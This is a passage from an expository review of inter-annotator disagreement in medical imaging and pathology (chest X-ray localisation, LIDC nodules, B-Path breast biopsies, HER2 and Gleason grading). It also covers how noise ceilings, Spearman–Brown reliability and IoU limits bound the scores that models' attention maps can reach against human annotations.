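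The way the test handles findings that appear in several separate places, such as fluid on both sides of the chest, probably also contributes. Qiu used only the largest area from the group under test but compared it with every area from the other group, so swapping the groups also changes which boxes the test compares. When Qiu drew one box around everything a group had marked for a finding, the swap mattered less. The benchmark radiologists beat their control on 5 of 7 findings, and the reference radiologists beat theirs on 4 of 7.

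The results also depend on how overlap is measured. When Qiu divided the overlap by the area of the predicted box alone, radiologists scored highest on 4 of 8 findings in both directions, compared with 2 each for class activation maps and Grad-CAM.

Across all these versions, radiologists beat their controls on four to seven findings, and the two standard types of map beat theirs on two or three, so the radiologists' lead can be as small as one finding. The comparison also slightly favours radiologists, because Qiu left out 40 cases in which only one group had marked the finding. These were the most complete disagreements, and the models' results were not filtered in this way.

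Box size can also reverse a comparison between two models. On CheXlocalize, the typical box from a class activation map was 3.56 times the size of the target, while the typical PACE box was 0.76 times its size. If the larger box contains the whole target, its IoU is 0.28, which easily passes a threshold of 0.1. With the usual cut-off for turning maps into boxes, PACE's pass rate was 5.6 percentage points lower than that of class activation maps. After Qiu adjusted the cut-offs to make the boxes similar in size, PACE's rate was 1.3 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Qiu chose the new cut-offs using the same X-rays, so the second result is only exploratory.

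### Tracing an X-ray while explaining it

Outlines show where radiologists think a finding is, but not how they reached that conclusion. For *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) recorded 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries explaining their readings of chest X-rays aloud while clicking and dragging the cursor over the areas they were considering. The dataset has 103,592 explanations for 50,312 X-rays.

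The team used Fleiss' kappa to measure agreement on labels across 22,712 X-rays, each read about twice on average. They counted a finding as present if the radiologist identified it in the explanation.

| Finding | Kappa for the label | Median IoU of cursor traces |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.92 | 0.604 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.90 | 0.624 |
| Oedema | 0.71 | 0.637 |
| No finding | 0.71 | 0.619 |
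| Lung opacity | 0.44 | 0.634 |
| Pneumonia | 0.30 | 0.605 |

Sharma and colleagues attribute low kappas mainly to unclear definitions. Rarity cannot fully explain them, because fractures were also rare and had a kappa of 0.70. Pneumonia fits their explanation, since an X-ray can show a cloudy area without showing that an infection caused it.

Some of the agreement on labels may come from participants reading the same report, since they could open the original radiology report after about two minutes and typically spent 5.3 minutes on each X-ray. The kappas are also hard to reconcile with the average disagreement rates on a separate set of 300 X-rays, which were 37.6% for pneumothorax and 32.6% for pneumonia. Pneumothorax had a kappa of 0.92, so one would not expect it to have the higher disagreement rate, although the mix of X-rays may have differed.

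The cursor traces show almost none of the variation found in the labels. Their IoU is nearly the same for pneumothorax and pneumonia, and slightly higher for X-rays with no finding, which have no abnormality to point at. The traces therefore seem to measure mostly how radiologists generally move the cursor across a chest X-ray.

This fits what the participants did. A cursor trace records the places someone deliberately pointed at while speaking, including normal areas they were ruling out. It does not outline a finding or track eye movements, which are faster and largely unconscious. The median explanation had 66 cursor positions. Most traces covered the centre of the chest early and reached the edges later.

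Radiologists who cover most of the chest will overlap even if they are looking for different things. When Sharma and colleagues divided the X-rays into 16 zones, about a third of the traces followed a broad search pattern that covered 11.7 zones on average. Two people who each picked 12 of the 16 zones at random would share nine on average, which gives an IoU of about 0.6. This calculation does not establish the chance level for the published IoUs, because those come from heat maps, not zones. But it shows why 0.60 means little without a position control, which the study does not report for this comparison. Such a control could compare traces that different radiologists made on X-rays of different patients.

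More experienced radiologists agreed more on labels but not on traces. Kappa was 0.68 among second-year trainees and 0.79 among fully qualified radiologists, but the median IoU of their traces was 0.630 for the trainees and 0.602 for the qualified radiologists. That IoU did not rise with experience suggests that overlapping traces are not a sign of shared good judgement.

The radiologists' explanations had a mean similarity of only 0.35 on a scale that uses a language model to compare meanings. This does not prove that they had different reasons, because they spoke freely and, as Sharma and colleagues note, their explanations differed in order, detail and style. Two radiologists could give the same reason for a diagnosis and still get a low score if one also described the normal parts of the image.

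The team also tested whether training on the traces made a model's attention more like a radiologist's. They trained one vision-language model on the explanations alone and another on both the explanations and the traces. The model trained on both was more accurate on X-rays from other collections, at 62.7% compared with 52.3%. But its attention maps, produced with Grad-CAM, were no closer to the human traces, with a mean correlation of −0.004 compared with 0.083 for the model trained on explanations alone.

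### Where radiologists look

Eye tracking records what a radiologist looks at more closely than a cursor does. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods for chest x-rays*, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues (2021) compared gaze recordings from five radiologists with Grad-CAM maps and with maps from a classifier that has a built-in attention mechanism.

The team used scores that correct for where radiologists usually look, so that a saliency map would not score well just by matching a shared viewing habit, such as the tendency to look at the centre of a photograph. On one of these scores, Grad-CAM matched a radiologist's gaze about as well as another radiologist's gaze did.

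That comparison used one combined Grad-CAM map for each image rather than a separate map for each disease, so it cannot show whether the classifier and the radiologist linked the same area to the same diagnosis. A radiologist may also look at an area for a long time and conclude that it is normal.

### How many radiologists must agree that a nodule exists

Radiologists have to decide whether there is anything to mark before they can outline a finding. The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) studied this decision with CT scans, which show the chest in thin slices. Its radiologists looked for nodules, small round growths in the lung that may be an early sign of cancer.

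*The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)* (Armato et al., 2011) describes 1,018 lung scans, each read by four radiologists in two rounds. The radiologists first worked alone, then saw each other's marks without names and could change their own. They did not have to reach a consensus. At least one radiologist marked a nodule of 3 millimetres or more in 2,669 places, but all four did so in only 928, or about 35%.

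Since the radiologists had already reviewed one another's marks, simple oversights should account for fewer of the remaining differences. Some of these differences were about a finding's size or type rather than its presence, because a radiologist could mark the same spot as a smaller nodule or as something other than a nodule.

The number of radiologists who must agree on a nodule can greatly change a detection program's score. Suppose one program finds exactly the 928 nodules that all four radiologists marked. It finds 100% of the nodules if all four must agree, but only 35% if one radiologist's mark is enough. A second program that finds all 2,669 nodules marked by at least one radiologist makes no false alarms if one mark is enough, but 65% of its detections are false alarms if all four must agree.

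Radiologists face the same problem when researchers score them against one another. In an earlier LIDC study (2009), Armato and colleagues had four chest radiologists independently mark nodules on 25 scans. They then built several lists of "true" nodules from the marks of two or three of the radiologists and tested the others against each list. The lists ranged from 15 to 89 nodules, depending on whose marks the team used and how it combined them. The other radiologists found, on average, between 51.0% and 83.2% of the listed nodules, depending on how the team defined the truth.

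## Disagreement among pathologists about diagnoses and tissue regions

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, which they view under a microscope or as scanned images. A scanned slide can have billions of pixels, so only a small part fits on a screen at a useful magnification. A pathologist therefore has to find the tissue that matters and then decide what it shows, and two pathologists can disagree at either step.

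Thai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PathoGaze1.0*, recorded where 11 pathologists looked, and how they zoomed and panned, while searching 397 lymph node slides for breast cancer that had spread. They sort missed tumours into four kinds of error:

- Navigation error: the pathologist never brings the tumour into view at a sufficient magnification.
- Search error: the pathologist's eyes never rest on the tumour.
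- Recognition error: the pathologist looks at the tumour for less than half a second.
- Decision error: the pathologist looks at it for longer and still reaches the wrong diagnosis.

### Diagnoses of breast biopsies

The Breast Pathology Study (B-Path), whose main results appeared in 2015, measured disagreement about the diagnosis itself. In the study, 115 pathologists from eight US states each read 60 slides from a set of 240, one per breast biopsy, for a total of 6,900 diagnoses. The slides fell into four categories: benign tissue, atypia (abnormal growth that is not cancer but raises the risk of it), ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts) and invasive cancer.

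Three experts in breast pathology supplied the reference diagnoses. Each first read all 240 slides alone, and all three agreed on 75% of them. They settled the rest by discussion in four day-long meetings. The participants agreed with the reference diagnoses in 75.3% of their readings.

| Reference diagnosis | Participants agreed | Participants chose something more severe | Participants chose something less severe | Experts' own first readings agreed |
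|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, no atypia | 87% | 13% | – | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% | 97% |

The experts' figures in the last column are inflated because the experts wrote the reference themselves. Even so, one in five of their first readings of atypia slides differed from the diagnosis they later agreed on. The researchers also had no evidence that the experts' diagnoses predicted patients' outcomes better than the participants' did, so a diagnosis that differs from the reference is not necessarily wrong.

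B-Path included a much higher share of difficult slides than a pathologist normally sees. Atypia made up 30% of the set, compared with 4% to 10% of biopsies in practice. Joann Elmore and colleagues later adjusted the results to the usual mix of diagnoses among women in their fifties and estimated that pathologists would disagree roughly 8% of the time, according to The ASCO Post, a cancer news outlet.

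The adjustment raises average agreement but doesn't make diagnoses of atypia look more reliable. Suppose that 75 of 100 biopsies are benign and seven show atypia. At B-Path's rates, pathologists would give about ten of the benign biopsies a more severe diagnosis and would recognise only three or four of the seven with atypia. If they called most of those ten "atypia", the experts would reject most diagnoses of atypia. Gomes, Porto and colleagues (2014), in *Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology*, found something similar in 610 breast specimens that doctors had sent for a second opinion, which were probably harder than average. General pathologists had reported atypical ductal hyperplasia, a common form of atypia, in 74 of them, and the specialist confirmed it in 31.

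### Whether pathologists who mark the same tissue reach the same diagnosis

For 180 of the B-Path slides, all with atypia, DCIS or invasive cancer, the experts also agreed on one or more regions that supported the diagnosis. *Region of Interest Identification and Diagnostic Agreement in Breast Pathology* (Nagarkar, Mercan and colleagues, 2016) compared these regions with rectangles drawn by 44 other pathologists. Each participant could draw only one rectangle of limited size per slide, while the experts could mark several areas of any size. The score is therefore the share of the participant's rectangle that lies inside the experts' region, so a small rectangle inside a very large region scores 100%.

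When participants agreed with the reference diagnosis, the median overlap was 89%. When they disagreed, it was 53%. But the link between region and diagnosis was much weaker for atypia than for invasive cancer:

| Reference diagnosis | Mean overlap with the experts' region | Agreement on diagnosis when overlap was zero | Change in the odds of agreement per step of overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypia | 51% | 40% | × 1.2 |
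| DCIS | 73% | about 50% | × 1.6 |
| Invasive cancer | 93% | 75% | × 2.3 |

Nagarkar and colleagues divided overlap into five bands, so there are four steps from none to complete. For atypia, those four steps together roughly double the odds of agreeing with the experts, which would raise agreement from 40% to a little under 60%. By this rough calculation, even pathologists whose whole rectangle lay inside the experts' region would disagree with the experts' diagnosis about four times in ten. Most of the disagreement about atypia would then be about what the tissue is rather than where to look.

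The 93% for invasive cancer needs some caution because invasive tumours usually cover a large area, so a rectangle could easily land inside one by chance. Nagarkar and colleagues report no position control to measure how often this would happen.

Pathologists who marked entirely different tissue still often reached the same diagnosis. One explanation is that a slide can contain several pieces of evidence that are each sufficient, like the dull plot and terrible acting in the film review. According to *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures*, the experts settled on 428 regions for the 240 slides, nearly two per slide, and they may have left out others that would also have supported the diagnosis. A more mundane explanation is that the software required pathologists to draw a rectangle but did not check that it supported their final diagnosis.

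### Looking at the right tissue and misreading it

Brunyé, Balla and colleagues (2023), in *From Image to Diagnosis*, separated the steps of diagnosis by tracking the eye movements of 70 trainees and 20 fully qualified pathologists. Each participant read 14 breast biopsy slides from the B-Path collection, drew a rectangle around the critical tissue, described its features in writing and chose a diagnosis. The team analysed 1,075 readings.

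| Step | Share of readings |
|---|---|
| Looked at the experts' region at least once | 94% |
| Drew a rectangle that overlapped it at all | 68% |
| Described the features in their own rectangle correctly | 64% |
| Chose the experts' diagnosis | 44% |

In 463 readings, participants looked at the experts' region, marked it with a rectangle and described that rectangle correctly. They still chose a different diagnosis in 35% of those readings.

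Whether the rectangles overlapped did not significantly predict a correct diagnosis after the team accounted for the slide and the description. This seems to conflict with the 2016 results, but Brunyé and colleagues compared people reading the same slide. Comparing across slides can make the link between overlap and agreement look stronger, because easy slides with large tumours raise both. The 2023 study also counted any overlap, however small, and included benign slides, which often have no particular spot to mark.

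The written description mattered far more. Participants chose the experts' diagnosis in 61% of readings with a correct description and 13% of readings with an incorrect one. Part of this link may exist because the words for describing a lesion often imply its diagnosis. The two breast pathologists who graded the descriptions also disagreed at first. They gave the same grade to only 68% of them, but reached 94% agreement after reviewing their differences.

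This is a problem for any check that relies on location. An attention map can show that a model gave weight to the right tissue, but human readers also looked at the right tissue in 94% of readings, and more than half of all readings ended in a different diagnosis from the experts'. Gaze has another weakness as a human standard. Brunyé and colleagues found that people who looked at a region for more than 0.6 seconds were less likely to describe it correctly, perhaps because people look longer when they are uncertain.

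### Grading tumours on a scale

Many pathology tasks require a grade on a scale, and treatment can depend on which side of a boundary a tumour falls. For example, doctors use the protein PD-L1 to help decide which lung cancer patients should receive immunotherapy. Pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells that carry it and place the result in one of three categories: below 1%, 1% to 49%, and 50% or more.

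In *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm*, Hondelink, Hüyük and colleagues (2021) had three lung pathologists score 199 samples independently. All three chose the same category for 124 samples, or 62%, and any two agreed 75% of the time. The percentages they assigned differed by only eight points on average, but a small difference near a cut-off can change the category.

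The team's algorithm agreed with the pathologists' average score in 79% of the samples reserved for testing. As with merged rationales, an average is easier to match than one person's score, so this result does not show that the algorithm is more reliable than a pathologist.

*Augmented interpretation of HER2, ER, and PR in breast cancer* (Jung, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports how three pathologists graded 201 tumours from 0 to 3+ for HER2, a protein that some breast cancer drugs target. They all agreed on 99 tumours, and on three others each gave a different grade. The table shows how agreement varied with the majority grade. The figure for grade 0 was calculated from the published totals.

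| Majority grade | Tumours | All three agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 3+ | 49 | 73.5% |
| 2+ | 91 | 46.2% |
| 1+ | 34 | 26.5% |
| 0 | 24 | 50% |

An AI system matched the majority grade on 90% of the tumours on which all three pathologists agreed. The published counts imply that the figure was 55% when only two agreed. A single accuracy figure, here 72%, does not show this difference.

The pathologists then re-examined the tumours they had graded differently from the AI system, this time with its results on the screen. Full agreement rose from 49% to 74%, and from 26.5% to 70.7% for grade 1+. But people also agree more when they defer to the same source. The AI system had tended to grade lower than the pathologists, and their revised grades shifted downward. A reference annotation made with a model's help would not be independent of that model.

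Pathologists grade prostate cancer by Gleason pattern, according to how far the glands have lost their normal structure. Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2024), in *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, measured whether pathologists also agree on the reasons for these grades. Groups of three pathologists marked areas on 1,015 small tissue samples and chose an explanation for each area from a fixed list. Agreement on whether a pattern was present varied between groups, with kappa ranging from 0.23 to 1.00. Kappa for the explanations averaged 0.61 for "individual glands" and 0.50 for "poorly formed glands" but only 0.18 for "compressed glands" and 0.15 for "single cells". Agreement on still finer explanations was mostly slight.

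The annotators had seen an earlier grade for each sample, which probably raised their agreement on the patterns, but they had no such guide for the explanations. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) also reports limited agreement about what supports a diagnosis. When three pathologists each named the five concepts most relevant to a diagnosis, any two shared only two or three on average.

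### Reading the same slide twice

An evaluator might use one pathologist as the standard to avoid disagreement between pathologists. To measure individual consistency, researchers asked 49 pathologists from the eight B-Path states to reread the same 60 breast slides at least nine months after their first reading.

| Diagnosis | Same pathologist, two readings | Different pathologists, first reading |
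|---|---|---|
| Benign, no atypia | 84% | 77% |
| Atypia | 53% | 43% |
| DCIS | 84% | 79% |
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% |

Different pathologists disagreed about atypia 57% of the time, and individual pathologists disagreed with themselves 47% of the time. Using a single annotator would therefore remove less than a fifth of the disagreement and hide the rest.

These figures suggest that most of the disagreement comes from slides so close to a boundary that the same pathologist can go either way. If pathologists differed mainly in their personal standards for atypia, each would be consistent over time. Personal standards may matter more for PD-L1. Hondelink and colleagues cite a study by Cooper and colleagues in which pathologists changed their own assessment in 8% to 10% of cases but disagreed with one another in 16% to 18%. An hour of training did not improve agreement.

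Where a pathologist looks can also change over time. Thai and colleagues invited eight of their participants back after 12 months and show an example of one who examined the same slides with different eye movements. How closely a model matched that person's gaze would depend on which session the evaluator used.

### Where a check on reasons is most needed

An overseer most needs a model's reasons when the correct answer is disputed, because accuracy is then not very informative. The diagnosis can also change treatment. A woman with atypia may need only closer monitoring, while a diagnosis of DCIS can lead to surgery or radiation. Yet atypia scores lowest on every measure in the breast studies: agreement with experts, overlap of regions and consistency over time.

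Agreement on a category depends on how gradually it passes into the next, so agreement is not always lowest in the middle of a scale. DCIS lies between atypia and invasive cancer, yet participants agreed with the experts on it 84% of the time. The three pathologists agreed on only half of the tumours with HER2 grade 0, which is at the end of its scale.

Checking a model's reasons is also useful on clear cases, because a model could get them all right by using a shortcut, like the X-ray classifiers that relied on the letters in the corner. Pathologists agree well enough about the regions of invasive cancer for their markings to expose such a model, if a position control rules out the effect of tumour size. For atypia, a low match score is much weaker evidence of a fault, since on average only half of a pathologist's rectangle lay inside the experts' region.

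### Attention maps and pathologists' regions

Recent studies often compare pathology models with very few pathologists. In *Can Protein-Derived Knowledge Improve Pathology Foundation Models?* (2026), one invited pathologist annotated three breast cancer slides, and the study compared these annotations with the model's heat maps by eye. In *The Next Layer* (2025), a far larger study, in-house pathologists outlined seven kinds of tissue on 300 lung cancer slides, and the study used the Dice coefficient to score attention maps against the tumour outlines. This tests whether a map finds the tumour, which is simpler than explaining why a tumour deserves a particular grade.

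Other researchers show pathologists the finished map. In *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026), pathologists confirmed that the highlighted areas were consistent with tumour, which the paper describes as qualitative evidence, not pixel-level validation. A reviewer who sees the map first may look for reasons to accept it, and Mittmann and colleagues warn that heat maps carry a high risk of this confirmation bias.

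Comparing a model's map with more than one human standard gives the map several chances to match one of them, unless researchers decide in advance which standard applies. *MMNavAgent* (2026) compares a model's map with eye-tracking data and with areas marked by two pathologists, one in Europe and one in Asia. The map agreed with the eye tracking in places and also highlighted an additional area that the European pathologist had marked. The paper counts both results as successes.

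*Region of interest (ROI) selection using vision transformer for automatic analysis* uses the strictest rule, counting a region as suitable for HER2 grading only if all three experts chose it. Under this rule, picking a region that only two experts chose counts as an error. The paper's model reached 97.2% accuracy at the recommended magnification.

*Agentic Visual Reasoning in Whole-Slide Pathology Images via Active Perception* (2026) includes a test that does not require pathologists to agree on a region. Pathologists diagnosed each slide using only a short series of images from it, without knowing who or what had selected them. They were right 82.9% of the time with images that the study's AI system had chosen, 50.9% with those from another AI system and 34.3% with randomly chosen tissue. A model can pass this test by finding sufficient evidence that no annotator marked. The test still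 needs a correct diagnosis for each slide, so disagreement over a category such as atypia would still affect the results.

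## The highest score a model can reach against annotators who disagree

If annotators mark different evidence in the same item, no single attention map can match all of them. The ceiling is the highest match score any model could reach against a given set of annotators. An evaluator needs to know the ceiling because a score of 0.5 is nearly as good as possible if the ceiling is 0.55, but mediocre if it is 1. Many researchers use the agreement between annotators as the ceiling, but for the common match scores the real ceiling is usually higher.

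### The ceiling on a correlation

Suppose several annotators rate how much each region of an image matters, and a researcher correlates a model's attention map with their average rating. The standard theory treats each rating as a true value plus noise:

y_ij = t_i + e_ij

Here y_ij is annotator j's rating of region i, t_i is the region's true value and e_ij is the annotator's error. The theory assumes that errors average to zero and are unrelated to the true values, to other annotators' errors and to the model's map.

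The same equation works for highlights if a marked word counts as 1 and an unmarked word as 0. The true value of a word is then the share of all possible annotators who would mark it. "True" here means only the average answer of a very large group of similar people, who can be wrong about the evidence.

Reliability is the share of variation in the ratings that comes from the true values. For a single annotator it is

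ρ_1 = Var(t) / (Var(t) + Var(e))

Averaging k annotators divides the error variance by k, which gives the Spearman–Brown formula, published in 1910:

ρ_k = kρ_1 / (1 + (k − 1)ρ_1)

The ceiling follows in three steps:

1. The map's covariance with the average rating equals its covariance with the true values, because the errors are unrelated to the map.
2. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. The average rating has a larger standard deviation than the true values, because it still contains some noise. The ratio of the smaller to the larger is √ρ_k.
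3. The noise therefore shrinks the correlation by that factor:

observed correlation = true correlation × √ρ_k

Charles Spearman described this shrinkage, called attenuation, in 1904. A perfect model has a true correlation of 1, so the ceiling is √ρ_k.

If a single annotator's reliability is 0.35, the average of three annotators has a reliability of 1.05/1.70, or 0.62, and the ceiling is the square root of that, 0.79. A model with a true correlation of 0.60 would score about 0.47 against these annotators, and one with 0.70 would score about 0.55. Both scores look low on their own, but less so when compared with the ceiling.

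### Reliability or its square root

Recent papers use both ρ_k and √ρ_k as the ceiling. Each is correct for some comparisons, as the example with three annotators shows.

| Comparison | Expected value | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two annotators | ρ_1 | 0.35 |
| Correlation of one annotator with the average of three others | √(ρ_1ρ_3) | 0.46 |
| Correlation between the averages of two separate groups of three | ρ_3 | 0.62 |
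| Correlation of a perfect model with the average of three | √ρ_3 | 0.79 |
| Share of variance in that average that a perfect model explains | ρ_3 | 0.62 |

Two groups of annotators correlate less with each other than a perfect model does with one group, because noise in both groups' averages lowers the correlation. The perfect model's correlation with one group is 0.79. Explained variance is the square of the correlation, so the model can explain at most 0.62 of the variance, which equals the correlation between the two groups.

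The second row is a useful but low benchmark. The model that scored 0.47 does as well as a typical annotator, even though its true correlation is only 0.60. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) report both this benchmark and the square-root ceiling in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*. They asked people and 16 language models how strongly phrases such as "a chiseled jawline" suggest a woman, a man or a non-binary person. For women and non-binary people, the models' correlations with the average human rating were around or above those of a typical rater. That doesn't make the models better judges than people, because a single rater's answers contain personal noise that a model's answers may not.

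*SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) also uses the square root of reliability as the ceiling. It compares the output of a group of language models with the average of eight human ratings of how strongly various properties apply to a word. For words without context, reliability was 0.84, so the ceiling was 0.92. The models' correlation with the average rating was 0.73, or 80% of the ceiling.

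In *Pixels over Symbols* (2026), Bai, Lei and colleagues compared neural networks with people on memory tasks. They split the 20 participants in each task into two groups of ten and instead used the correlation between the groups as the ceiling for a model's correlation with one group. This correlation shows how well one group predicts the other, but a model with little noise of its own could exceed it. The best networks reached 64% of this figure. If the two groups correlated at 0.70, for instance, the proper ceiling would be the square root of that, 0.84, and the same score would be only 54% of it. Using reliability in place of its square root makes a model look closer to the limit than it is. Van Bree and colleagues warned about this confusion in 2025, according to Maier, Gruaz and colleagues in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026).

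*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) used language models to predict which of 21 survey questions would divide ideological groups most. Results from two random halves of the real respondents correlated at only 0.35. One model's predictions correlated with a half at 0.47, which is higher than 0.35 but still below the square-root ceiling of 0.59 for a half.

Models can be noisy too, for example if retraining a network changes its attention map. The ceiling is then the square root of the product of the annotators' reliability and the model's. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) makes such an adjustment, estimating a model's reliability from the average correlation between the predictions of ten variants. If three annotators have a reliability of 0.62 and the model's is 0.80, accounting for the model's noise lowers the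 ceiling from 0.79 to 0.70.

### A measured case

In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the highest score a classifier could reach when sorting street images by how risky they look. In 70 sessions, participants gave 3,669 ratings of how safe they would feel at 494 locations in Huddersfield, England. Two people who rated the same image differed by an average of 1.17 points on a five-point scale.

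The team randomly split each image's raters into two halves, correlated the halves' average ratings across images, and repeated this 2,000 times. The mean correlation was 0.356. The Spearman–Brown formula with k = 2 turns this into the reliability of the full set of ratings:

2 × 0.356 / (1 + 0.356) = 0.525

Parkinson and colleagues give the ceiling as 0.737, but the square root of the 0.525 reliability is 0.725. A ceiling of 0.737 would require a reliability of 0.543. The difference hardly affects the result, because the classifier's correlation with the average ratings was 0.262, about 36% of either ceiling. Squaring 0.36 gives 0.13, so the classifier explained about 13% of the reliable variation in the ratings. Human disagreement therefore accounts for only part of its low score.

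The ceiling depends on the number of ratings per image. Parkinson and colleagues estimate that it would be about 0.37 with one rating, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. The same classifier would then score roughly 0.13, 0.28 and 0.31, so two studies can report very different correlations for equally good models. These estimates are approximate because the formula assumes that every image has the same number of ratings, whereas most images had about five and 16 images had about 64.

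### Why overlap scores behave differently

The square-root formula does not apply to IoU, which compares sets instead of graded values. Suppose one annotator marks 100 pixels and another marks 200 pixels that include those 100. Their IoU is 100/200, or 0.50.

A model that marks the 100 shared pixels and some of the other 100, for a total of s pixels, has an IoU of 100/s with the first annotator and s/200 with the second.

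| Pixels marked by the model | IoU with the first annotator | IoU with the second annotator | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 141 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

No prediction can score above 0.75. Leaving out pixels that both annotators marked lowers the score against each of them, and so does adding pixels that neither marked. Every model in the table beats the human agreement of 0.50, including the two that copy one annotator. A copy gets a perfect score against the annotator it copies, but the human agreement score doesn't include comparisons of annotators with themselves.

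The compromise of 141 pixels is the fairest to both annotators but has the lowest mean of the three, so mean IoU here rewards a model for siding with one annotator. If an evaluator counted only each model's lower score, the compromise would rank first, with 0.71 against 0.50.

A general limit follows from a known property of IoU. If 1 − IoU is treated as a distance between two sets, a detour through a third set is never shorter than the direct route. The model's distances to two annotators must therefore add up to at least the distance between them. Averaged over all pairs of annotators, this gives

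highest mean IoU ≤ (1 + mean IoU between annotators) / 2

For the post about immigration, the three annotators' mean IoU with one another is 0.61, so no classifier's mean IoU with them could exceed about 0.81. The first classifier, which highlighted the same words as annotator 1, has a mean IoU of 0.80 with the three annotators, and the second has 0.70. Both scores are higher than the annotators' agreement with one another, and the first is almost at the limit. Across the whole HateXplain collection, where annotators' mean IoU was 0.35, the formula gives a limit of 0.675.

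With three or more annotators, the ceiling can be lower than this limit. Suppose three people each mark the same two words plus one word of their own. Any two of them have an IoU of 0.50, and the best prediction has a mean IoU of 0.67. Now suppose each person marks three of the same four words, and each leaves out a different one. The IoU between any two people is still 0.50, but a model that marks all four words scores 0.75 against each of them. Average agreement alone therefore cannot determine the exact ceiling, so an evaluator has to search for the best prediction using the annotators' actual marks.

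The highest score a model can reach also depends on the metric. When one annotator marks only "dull" and another marks only "terrible", a model gets a mean IoU of 0.50 whether it marks both words or copies either annotator. Its mean token F1 is 0.67 if it marks both words and 0.50 if it copies one annotator.

### Beating human agreement is not superhuman

In simulations, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) found that models can score higher than the level of agreement between annotators (*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*). The belief that they cannot is common in research on text. For example, the main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) is that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. This belief seems natural because a model can hardly be expected to agree with people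 who disagree with one another.

Suppose annotators label posts as hateful or not, and each is right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 82% of the time. A model that always gives the right label agrees with each annotator 90% of the time. A model that is right 95% of the time agrees with each annotator 86% of the time, which is still more often than the annotators agree with each other.

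In this example the second model really is more accurate than an annotator, but agreement alone does not prove it. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) derives an upper bound on how accurate the average annotator could be, given how often annotators agree. It assumes that one annotator is more likely to be right about an item when another is. For K annotators, the bound is

average accuracy ≤ √[(1/K²) Σ_i Σ_j P(annotators i and j agree)]

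The sum includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves. If three annotators agree with one another 80% of the time, the bound is 93%. To show that a model is better than the average annotator, a researcher would therefore have to show that its accuracy is above 93%, not just that it agrees with people more than 80% of the time.

Overlap scores are even weaker evidence, because a model can score high by learning the annotators' drawing habits, as CheXseg may have done on X-rays.

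### When annotators share a bias

The correlation ceiling assumes that annotators make independent errors. If they share an error, the calculation treats it as part of the true value.

Suppose the true values account for 25% of the variance in a single annotator's ratings, a bias shared by all annotators for 10%, and individual noise for 65%. Two annotators then correlate at 0.35, as in the first example, so a researcher with three annotators would again calculate a ceiling of 0.79. But a model whose ratings matched the true values exactly would score only 0.66. It could reach 0.79 only by also reproducing the shared bias.

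Shared bias can also rank a worse model above a better one. A model with a true correlation of 0.70 that ignores the bias would score 0.46 against these annotators. A model with a true correlation of only 0.60, but a correlation of 0.40 with the bias, would score 0.57. Adding annotators with the same bias would not help, because averaging removes only individual noise.

Tan and Deng (2026), in *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment*, found such an effect in brain recordings of 63 people looking at photographs of Berlin streets. Every participant saw the same photographs in the same two blocks, so anything that changed between the blocks could make their recordings look alike. Before Tan and Deng corrected for this, a comparison pattern based only on which block each photograph was in reached 78% of their ceiling. After the correction, its correlation with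 the recordings fell from 0.22 to −0.01. In image annotation, a shared tendency to mark the centre could have the same effect, and a position control can detect it. Instructions that steer everyone towards the same mistake could also have this effect, but a position control can't detect that.

Lasting differences between annotators can make the estimated ceiling too low. If each annotator has a stable viewpoint, a model with access to the annotators' identities can predict some of the variation that the formula counts as noise. Maier and colleagues studied a similar problem in brain research, where scientists often fit a model to each person separately. They found that the usual methods then underestimate the ceiling, and they recommend reporting a range from the raw score to the raw score divided by the estimated ceiling, capped at 1. For the street classifier, the range would be 0.26 to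 0.36.

### Dividing by an uncertain ceiling

Dividing an observed correlation by the ceiling, which is the square root of the annotations' reliability, gives an estimate of the true correlation. Reliability is itself estimated from a limited number of annotations, and when it is low, small errors in it change the result a lot. With an observed correlation of 0.10, an estimated reliability of 0.04 gives a corrected correlation of 0.50. An estimated reliability of 0.005 would give 1.41, which is impossible for a correlation.

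In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) correlated two measures of how hard photographs are for a neural network to learn, within each of 100 categories of photograph. Both measures vary from one training run to the next, so they divided each correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. In 70 of the 100 categories the result was above 1 or below −1, which is impossible for a true correlation, and the largest was about 24,000. Each measure was an average over only two training runs, and some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero or negative.

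Estimating the correlation and the reliabilities from separate data does not solve the problem. Li and Ni prove that, under fairly general conditions, the correction has an infinite mean squared error even with separate training runs, because an estimated reliability can still be arbitrarily close to zero.

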